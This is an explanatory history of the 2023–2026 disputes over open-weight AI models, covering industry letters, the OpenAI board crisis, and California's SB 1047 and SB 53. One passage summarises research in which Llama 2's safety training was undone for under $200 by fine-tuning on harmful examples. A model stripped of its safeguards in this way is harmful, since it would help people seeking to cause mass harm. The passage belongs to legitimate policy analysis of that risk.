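The letter that Andreessen Horowitz sent to Biden on 3 November had fewer signatories and was more hostile. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) describes the signatories as academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI start-ups. The Press Herald reported that they included Mensch, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". The firm recruited about 15 people, including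 LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The signatories objected that the order defined the models it covered too broadly, and that reporting to the government would burden small companies and developers of open models.

Le agrees that the reporting duty would weigh most on start-ups, but the order's threshold of 10^26 operations made that unlikely. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so training it took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the threshold, so even Meta would not have had to report it. The signatories had better reason to fear future rules, because officials could change the threshold and Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult on whether open weights needed their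 own rules.

In the letter, Andreessen Horowitz also falsely told Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem, the fact that researchers cannot fully explain how a model reaches its outputs. If that were true, engineers could check a model for hidden goals, and much of the case for existential risk would fall. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Neel Nanda, who leads research on this problem at Google DeepMind. He thought almost any researcher in the field should have known the claim was false. Yudkowsky is a committed opponent of the firm, but two people on its own side conceded the point. Martin Casado, the partner who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, admitted under questioning that it was untrue, and Carmack said he had not proofread what he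 signed and did not care much about that issue. As with the letter that called for a pause, signatures on this one are therefore better evidence of support for the cause than of agreement with the text.

On 5 December IBM and Meta founded an organisation for the cause, the AI Alliance. Its more than 50 founding members included AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, NASA, Yale and Imperial College London. They promised shared safety benchmarks, open models and better information for policymakers, but made no specific demand of any government. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not join. Stability AI joined, although its head, Emad Mostaque, had signed the call for a pause in March.

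### The people who signed more than once

| Person | Position in 2023 | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | European letter, Mozilla's statement, letter to Biden |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Meta's statement, letter to Biden |
| Ben Horowitz | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Meta's statement, letter to Biden |
| Tobi Lütke | Chief executive, Shopify | Meta's statement, letter to Biden |
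| Amjad Masad | Chief executive, Replit | Meta's statement, letter to Biden |
| Arthur Mensch | Chief executive, Mistral | Mozilla's statement, letter to Biden |
| Cédric O | Adviser to Mistral | European letter, Mozilla's statement |
| Julien Chaumond | Chief technology officer, Hugging Face | Meta's statement, Mozilla's statement |
| John Borthwick | Chief executive, Betaworks (investor) | Meta's statement, Mozilla's statement |

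LeCun is the only scientist in the table known for research, and everybody else ran, funded or advised a company. The table may miss some signatories, because Mozilla displays only the first 82 of its signatures.

Several of the signatories had ties to Mistral. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the company in Paris in the spring of 2023, and it became known for its open-weight models. Zu Fürstenberg's firm invested in it that June, as did the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, who signed Meta's statement in July. Andreessen Horowitz led a much larger investment in December, about five weeks after Mensch had signed the firm's letter to Biden. In the meantime, France, Germany and Italy had pushed the EU to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. They got part of what they wanted, as the final AI Act exempts most open models from some of its paperwork, but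 not those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

These investments help explain how the organisers knew one another and why they answered so quickly, but not why 1,800 people, many of them academics and campaigners with no stake in Mistral, signed Mozilla's statement.

### Why the rules fall hardest on open weights

If a law required developers to prevent their models from helping anyone make a weapon, OpenAI could close suspicious customers' accounts and repair the model when someone found a way around its safeguards. Mistral could do neither once people had downloaded its weights, so it would have to remove the dangerous ability irreversibly before release or keep the weights private.

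Licensing and liability rules can both end open release, even if they treat all developers alike on paper. A regulator that insists on being able to withdraw a dangerous model can never license an open one. Under liability rules, a company that sells access can add the cost of possible lawsuits to its prices, but a developer earns nothing from a free download and might still have to pay for harm a stranger caused with it. Programmers had feared laws like this since the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export.

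In his letter *Keep Open Source Free* (2023), Ng argued, as LeCun did, that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. The same language model might summarise medical records or write jokes, and only the medical product would need inspection. This works well when a known company operates the product, but it does little about a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because he will not ask for approval.

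Safety advocates accept nearly all of this description, but it worries them because the developer has only one chance to get the decision right. *AI 37 Moving Too Fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a developer who tests an open model before release must also test every version that somebody could cheaply make from it, since those versions are in effect part of the release.

Making such versions is cheap. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model using one graphics processor and less than $200. They trained the model further on examples of the behaviour Meta had trained it to avoid. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their two tests and kept its general abilities. A model of 2023 could do only limited damage, but the method does not depend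 on the model being weak.

Defenders of openness reply that what matters is marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. This is the right comparison, and it supported their case for the models of 2023. In a RAND Corporation exercise published in January 2024, teams planning a biological attack with a language model showed no statistically significant advantage over teams with only the internet. But marginal risk changes as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Users can remove such safeguards from an open model.

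Their other argument is that outsiders find flaws that a company would miss or hide. The Mozilla signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison". This holds for ordinary software, where a programmer reports the flaw, somebody writes a repair, and users install it. With a published model, however, a person who wants the dangerous behaviour can keep the old copy. Open weights let researchers study how models work and build better safeguards for later ones, but they are much less useful for containing a model that is already dangerous.

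In March 2024, while the US Commerce Department was consulting on open models, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter from civil society groups and academics that urged "great caution" about regulating such models. That July the department advised against restrictions for now and recommended that officials monitor the risks so that they could act if the evidence changed.

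The coalition returned two years later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), some Trump administration officials wanted to limit open models, and many of the most popular ones are Chinese. On 24 July 2026 a group of 25 organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). At least ten of them, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Mistral and Hugging Face, had been represented among the 2023 signatories. This time the organisations conceded the safety side's main point, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

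In 2023 the signatories could describe the dispute as the leading laboratories against everybody else, but by 2026 those laboratories disagreed with one another. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, reports in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that OpenAI and Google signed the letter the day after it appeared, and that it eventually had more than 200 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and Willison (2026) notes that it published its own position on open weights three days after the letter.

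### What each group stood to gain

Academics needed open models for their work. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's system cannot look inside it, retrain it, or repeat an experiment after the company has changed it. In March 2023 a Stanford group turned Meta's smallest LLaMA model into a capable chatbot for less than $600. This interest is financial only in a loose sense, and safety researchers share it, because many of their experiments also use open models.

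Start-ups worried about higher costs and about depending on larger companies. Casado told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. If Meta and Mistral stopped publishing models, start-ups that built on those models would have to buy access from OpenAI or Google, which might also be their competitors.

Meta's reason was strategic. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing a good free model costs it few sales and makes it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices for theirs. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's technology, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. Meta's openness had limits. The Llama 2 licence required services with more than 700 million monthly users to get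 Meta's permission to use the models, and the Open Source Initiative, whose director signed Mozilla's statement, said it was not an open-source licence. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which of its most advanced models it released.

The investors had a direct interest in open source. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz's submission to the US government, describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Biden's order seems to have turned that interest into a political campaign. In a podcast transcribed by StationLM, a speaker for the firm called the order "the big eye opener", because it restricted computing power and questioned the value of open source for the first time. Horowitz complained to Axios about the order's treatment of open-source software (*AI startups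 and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). He called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the largest firms had shaped the rules for their own benefit. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), an August 2025 podcast episode recorded after the change of government, the firm's partners recalled how the earlier warnings had caught technologists off guard. According to a16z's notes, the episode also explains why open source is "not just ideology, but business strategy".

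Other signatories did not believe in the danger. Ng told the Press Herald that he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct" and regretted not having opposed the idea more strongly. Anyone who holds that view would see no benefit in even a small burden on open models, whether or not they have money in the industry.

### LeCun, Ng and Li: interest or conviction?

Both sides accused each other of bad faith that autumn. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes Ng's charge that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". LeCun made a similar accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. *Biden's AI Executive Order* records that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind disputed this. Geoffrey Hinton replied that his own case did not fit the theory, since he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

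A list of financial ties is not enough to show who is sincere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time received money from big technology companies or worked for one. Hinton spent a decade at Google and had invested in the start-up Cohere, yet he became the best-known person to warn of the danger. It is more useful to ask whether a person's view came before the tie, and whether they ever lost anything by holding it.

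LeCun's best-known remarks on the danger of AI all came after he joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013, so the dates don't rule out that his job influenced them. But he supported openness before then. In May 2013 he and Yoshua Bengio held the first meeting of a research conference where anybody could read and comment on the submissions. Publishing papers is different from publishing powerful models, as Bengio's later views show, but the conference suggests that LeCun already favoured openness when he came to Meta. He also said for years that language models were a dead end, while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them. After leaving in late 2025 he did not revise his opinion of the danger, although his new company gains if investors agree that language models have no future. He seems sincere in not believing that AI will cause human extinction, but his commercial interests may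 have had more effect on what he was willing to sign, including a letter with an obviously false claim about his own field.

The dates are more helpful with Ng, because they show that his conviction came before his investment fund. He made his joke about Mars in 2015, three years before he started AI Fund, which builds and finances start-ups. He was working for Baidu at the time, so he was not free of interests, but nobody was then proposing the licences and reporting duties he later opposed. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic, one of the laboratories his allies were accusing, and his remarks did not soften. His theory about other people's motives is less well founded, because it fits Altman's proposal for licences but not Hinton's resignation.

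Fei-Fei Li is the hardest of the three to judge. She is a Stanford professor whose collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, helped start the modern boom in AI. In November 2023 she said she was more concerned about risks that were already here, such as disinformation and bias, though she did not deny the risk of extinction. She had also been campaigning since 2020 for public computing power for universities. She took both positions before founding her start-up, World Labs, in 2024 with backing from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. That summer she publicly opposed California's AI safety bill, as Andreessen Horowitz did.

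In August 2024 Li and 16 other academics also published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that laws making large commitments should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. Li had co-founded World Labs, Joelle Pineau ran AI research at Meta, and Ion Stoica, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. In October the group added a note that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations, without naming the people or the affiliations.

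Casper and his colleagues want more regulation, and they compare the demand for strong evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison is unfair to some of the people who make that demand, as Casper and his colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the coalition diverse. Arvind Narayanan, another of the 17, had made similar arguments for years. The missing disclosures still matter, because readers took the article as the advice of independent academics. Li's opinions probably did not change when she took the investors' money. In 2025 she helped lead an expert report for California that recommended more disclosure from developers, which a mere spokesperson for her investors would not have done. But the money gave her more reason to campaign on her opinions, and readers should have been able to know that.

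### The week OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and its duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity that ran several effective altruist projects.

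In the weeks before his dismissal, Altman had tried to remove Toner from OpenAI's board. She had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's conduct. *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO* (Gwern, 2023), a digest of news reports by a writer sympathetic to AI safety, summarises an account in which executives told Sutskever that the paper was not the real reason and that the aim was to increase the company's "independence" from effective altruism. On this account, the quarrel over the movement's influence had reached the board before the dismissal made it public.

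The board gave no detailed reason for firing Altman, and it lost control within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who regretted his part in the firing. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them sell their stock at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

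Many in the counter-movement saw Altman's firing as an attempt by effective altruists to destroy the most successful company in AI. Within days, Vinod Khosla, one of its investors, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Later evidence gives little support to this view. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of the week, said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had sent the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, which probably confirmed some people's suspicions, though Toner disputed his account of her part in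 it.

The episode hardened both camps anyway. Investors and engineers could now say that people worried about extinction had nearly wrecked a company, and they used this against safety advocates who had nothing to do with the board. They also rallied round Altman, whom they had accused in May of seeking a licence to shut out competitors. Safety advocates concluded that a board set up to restrain a company could not do so once investors and staff opposed it. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them. That left legislation as the main subject of dispute.

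### Who stayed out

Hinton signed none of these letters, and he later compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Bengio had more in common with the signatories, since he had spent his career in open academic research. In October 2023 he, Hinton and other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. A week later, two of Bengio's colleagues at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, signed Mozilla's statement.

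Bristow and colleagues list the risk of open models among the questions that do not divide people neatly into those who fear present harms and those who fear extinction. The choices made by critics of present harms support this. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, who study bias and error in AI systems, signed Mozilla's statement, as did Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. They wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the models. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who led the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, were not among the 82 names that Mozilla displays, and none of these critics was among the known signatories of the letter to Biden.

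Some of them also distrusted the alliance's main cause. In August 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* that large companies use the language of openness to win influence over developers and fend off regulation. They pointed out that a small company using free model weights still has to rent computers to run them, usually from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. West was Kak's colleague at AI Now, which Whittaker had co-founded.

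## How was California's AI safety bill SB 1047 defeated, and what passed afterwards?

California was already trying to regulate AI companies when Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded that governments had to do so. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it that May by 32 votes to 1. Its backers included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. A California law could have effects far beyond the state because most of the leading American laboratories are based there. Investors, open-source companies and several famous researchers spent the summer trying to stop the bill.

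### What the bill required

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and people on both sides often argued about a version he had already changed. This account is based on the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers of the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

The bill covered a model only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The operations threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order. The cost condition would have kept the bill from reaching smaller companies as chips improved. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and half as much a few years later, a developer would then need more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million.

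The bill concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

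Under the bill, before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing whether the model could cause critical harm and for handling the risks. The company chose its own tests, but it had to follow the plan and publish it with trade secrets removed. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 it would need a yearly audit by an outside firm, and it would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

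The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the smallest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

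Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from reporting dangers to the state or punish them for doing so. The bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks, and it covered warnings about models too small to fall under its other rules. Some of the bill's opponents supported these protections.

### What changed in August

Anthropic did much to reshape the bill. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support it as it stood, but offered to do so if legislators made a long list of changes. The company had published the first safety policy of this kind less than a year before. It reported that its leaders had worked on the policy for months, and that applying it to a single product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. It concluded that state officials would probably get the details wrong if they prescribed them. It proposed instead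 that the state let companies write their own plans, punish them for lying about those plans, and make them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Wiener accepted many of these changes on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

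| Subject | Before 15 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| Yearly report to the state | Sworn under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal penalty |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
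| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| People who fine-tune someone else's model | Covered above an amount of computation | Covered only if they also spend more than $10 million |
| Safety plans | Sent to the new division | Published, with redactions |

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was "not certain of this". It still disliked letting the state write binding rules for auditors and letting the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred. It also thought the bill's supporters had brought on much of the opposition by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

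### The campaign, from May to August

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded the previous December, objected in May that the bill would burden open-source developers and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. In June the start-up incubator Y Combinator, run by the e/acc sympathiser Garry Tan, organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 AI companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that voters could send to their representatives. Andrew Ng called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Yann LeCun warned on X that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop them developing it.

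Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies against market leaders who wanted to shut out rivals. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* contradicted this. No big technology company had publicly supported the bill. IBM opposed it, Google opposed it unless Wiener amended it, and Meta had expressed concerns. Every leading AI developer was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade association that was. Both investment firms also owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the bill's supposed beneficiaries. Transformer concedes that membership of a trade association is weak evidence of a company's own view, but OpenAI soon stated its view directly.

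On 21 August, the day of Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models. The company argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for federal agencies, which had the expertise, and that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to who would enforce the rules and hardly discussed the rules themselves. Its preference for federal law matched Altman's request to the Senate in 2023. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so opposing the state bill meant having no binding rules for the time being.

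Opposition from Newsom's own party probably mattered most. On 6 August Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and deprive universities of open models, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. A day later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties, since there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also saw little evidence that advanced models had contributed to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

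Lofgren and other Democrats from California's delegation to Congress then took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico suggested that she was thinking of her daughter, who might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied this on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station. The members of Congress acknowledged that the 15 August amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" in its construction (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

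Casper and colleagues also compare the Democrats' letter to Newsom with the tobacco debate, but a demand for more evidence can be right about one danger and wrong about another. They make a better point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. They also argue that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is self-defeating, because such rules produce evidence. This argument applies well to SB 1047's testing plans and incident reports, but less well to its penalties and its ban on releasing risky models.

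The supporters were fewer but just as eminent. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licences, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them liable for a catastrophe they had taken reasonable care to avoid. They added that AI systems that might cause a catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. On 26 August Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, said that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories asked Newsom to sign it, some of them against their employers' position.

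The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9.

### Would developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim referred to the version of the bill that required companies to certify their assessments of a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Perjury means wilfully swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake about future misuse would not have been perjury. Wiener called the claim "categorically false".

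Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful case in a letter on 2 August. The firm admitted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that officers would have to swear to very uncertain judgements, such as how large a future harm might be. It predicted that they would hire lawyers, list every conceivable danger, and produce uninformative documents. That is a reasonable criticism of sworn forecasts, and other disclosure laws have had this effect. The amendments of 15 August removed the penalty of perjury, so anyone who later repeated the warning about jail was citing a provision that no longer existed.

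### Would developers have answered for other people's changes?

The opponents were partly right on this point. The bill would have required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor altered copies of it posed an unreasonable risk, and to write a testing plan that allowed for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. For example, a company might have published the weights of a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon, relying on safety training that anyone could undo for $200. If somebody then used the altered model in an attack, the state could have sued the company.

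Under SB 1047, a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model became the developer of its own version, with its own duties. The original developer was not responsible for a disaster to which its model had not materially contributed. The safety duties fell on developers, and a start-up that made small changes to a model was not one, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to tell Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

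The bill's final text was also badly drafted. Its definition of an altered copy, read literally, left out models fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be nearly all fine-tuned models. But the requirement to plan for later changes did include cheap fine-tuning, so a court would have had to decide which provision prevailed.

Anthropic gave the best defence of this kind of liability in its July letter. No court would blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to refuse, so they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can undo the training.

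### Was it a ban on open models?

Lofgren argued that liability would lead developers to stop releasing open models, and that "kill switches" would scare off entrepreneurs, who would not build a product on a model that somebody else could turn off. The second objection was based on a misreading of the bill. A shutdown had to stop only the training and the copies that the developer controlled, which excluded copies on other people's computers. A start-up that rented access to a company's model could lose that access, but companies could already cut off their customers before the bill.

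The bill did not ban any open model then available. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, acknowledged this but made the stronger argument that the bill would lead to a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. This could well have happened, because once a model was capable enough to help significantly with a weapon and its safeguards were easy to remove, its developer would have struggled to show that publishing the weights was a reasonable risk. If no open model became that dangerous, developers would have had to do little more than paperwork. The word "ban" obscured the disagreement, which was about how dangerous open models would become and who should bear the risk.

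Opponents also said that start-ups would have to comply, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several it had funded had raised more than $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model, not to the money a company had raised. Few start-ups could spend that much on one training run, and one that did would hardly be the kind of small company the campaign described. The firm had a stronger legal objection, which was that the bill's definition of a developer did not mention any connection with California. Bengio and his co-signatories assured legislators that the law applied to developers doing business in the state, but the text did not say so, and courts would have had to infer that limit.

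### The polls

Both sides had polls to show that Californians agreed with them.

| Who paid for the poll | What respondents heard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | A proposal would require companies to test AI models for safety risks | 77% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | The bill would require safety tests, and would make developers liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions | 70% in favour, 13% against |
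| California Chamber of Commerce | The bill would create a state agency to decide how companies may develop AI, and might make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats; some say it would drive jobs out of the state | 28% in favour, 46% against |

Transformer reported the 77% as support for the bill, but respondents had approved the general idea of safety testing, which hardly anyone opposes when the question mentions no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's question was closer to the bill's text and described its two main duties accurately. However, it left out every argument against them, and few people would object to penalising a company that had not taken "appropriate" precautions.

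The Chamber of Commerce's question was much further from the bill's text. The bill let no agency decide how companies developed their models, and its penalty was based on the cost of training a $100 million model, so a small start-up could not owe tens of millions. Respondents also heard an argument against the bill and none for it. The 42-point difference between the last two polls reflects the wording of the questions more than the opinions of Californians, most of whom had probably never heard of the bill. The polls show that people liked the idea of safety rules, and that a few sentences about bureaucrats and lost jobs could turn many of them against it.

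### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) criticised it for choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

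These reasons don't fit together well. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more companies, which the bill's opponents would have liked even less. Regulating by use, as Ng had proposed, also does little to prevent someone from learning how to spread a disease from an ordinary chatbot.

Newsom gave the counter-movement the veto it wanted, but he did not agree with it. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention open-source software in the message, although at a technology conference earlier that month he had expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers.

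Nobody outside Newsom's office can know which argument or visitor persuaded him, but his veto message repeats a phrase from Lofgren, a Democrat in Congress. She had written that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used the same words in a sentence about the federal government's work. Investors and open-source companies had objected for months while the bill kept passing by large margins, so their campaign probably worked best by giving respected Democrats and academics arguments that a Democratic governor could adopt.

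Wiener responded that the companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, the news site Legal Dive reported. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked experts to help the state write workable safeguards. They included Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court.

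### The report, and SB 53

The group that Li helped to lead published its final report in June 2025. The report supported several parts of SB 1047, which Li had opposed ten months earlier. The group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also rejected the idea that legislators must wait until harm has happened, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause enormous damage.

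Wiener turned most of these recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047 because it would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to make it much more like California's new law.

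| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | No minimum | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
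| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 sets the same threshold for training computation as SB 1047 and adds a test of company revenue, so it focuses even more on large developers than the bill Newsom had criticised for ignoring small models. It was acceptable because it changed what developers had to do. Companies must tell the public how they address catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them if they don't do what they said, but they may release any model they choose. These duties fall about equally on developers of open and closed models, since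 a developer can publish a safety plan whether or not it publishes the weights. That removed the main reason open-source engineers had fought alongside investors.

The result closely resembles part of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which would have required companies to publish plans and punished them for misrepresenting those plans. It omits what Anthropic had called the core of that proposal, shared liability after a catastrophe. In its letter to Newsom, the company had warned that if the law required only disclosure, a company could publish a very weak plan and face little more than public disapproval.

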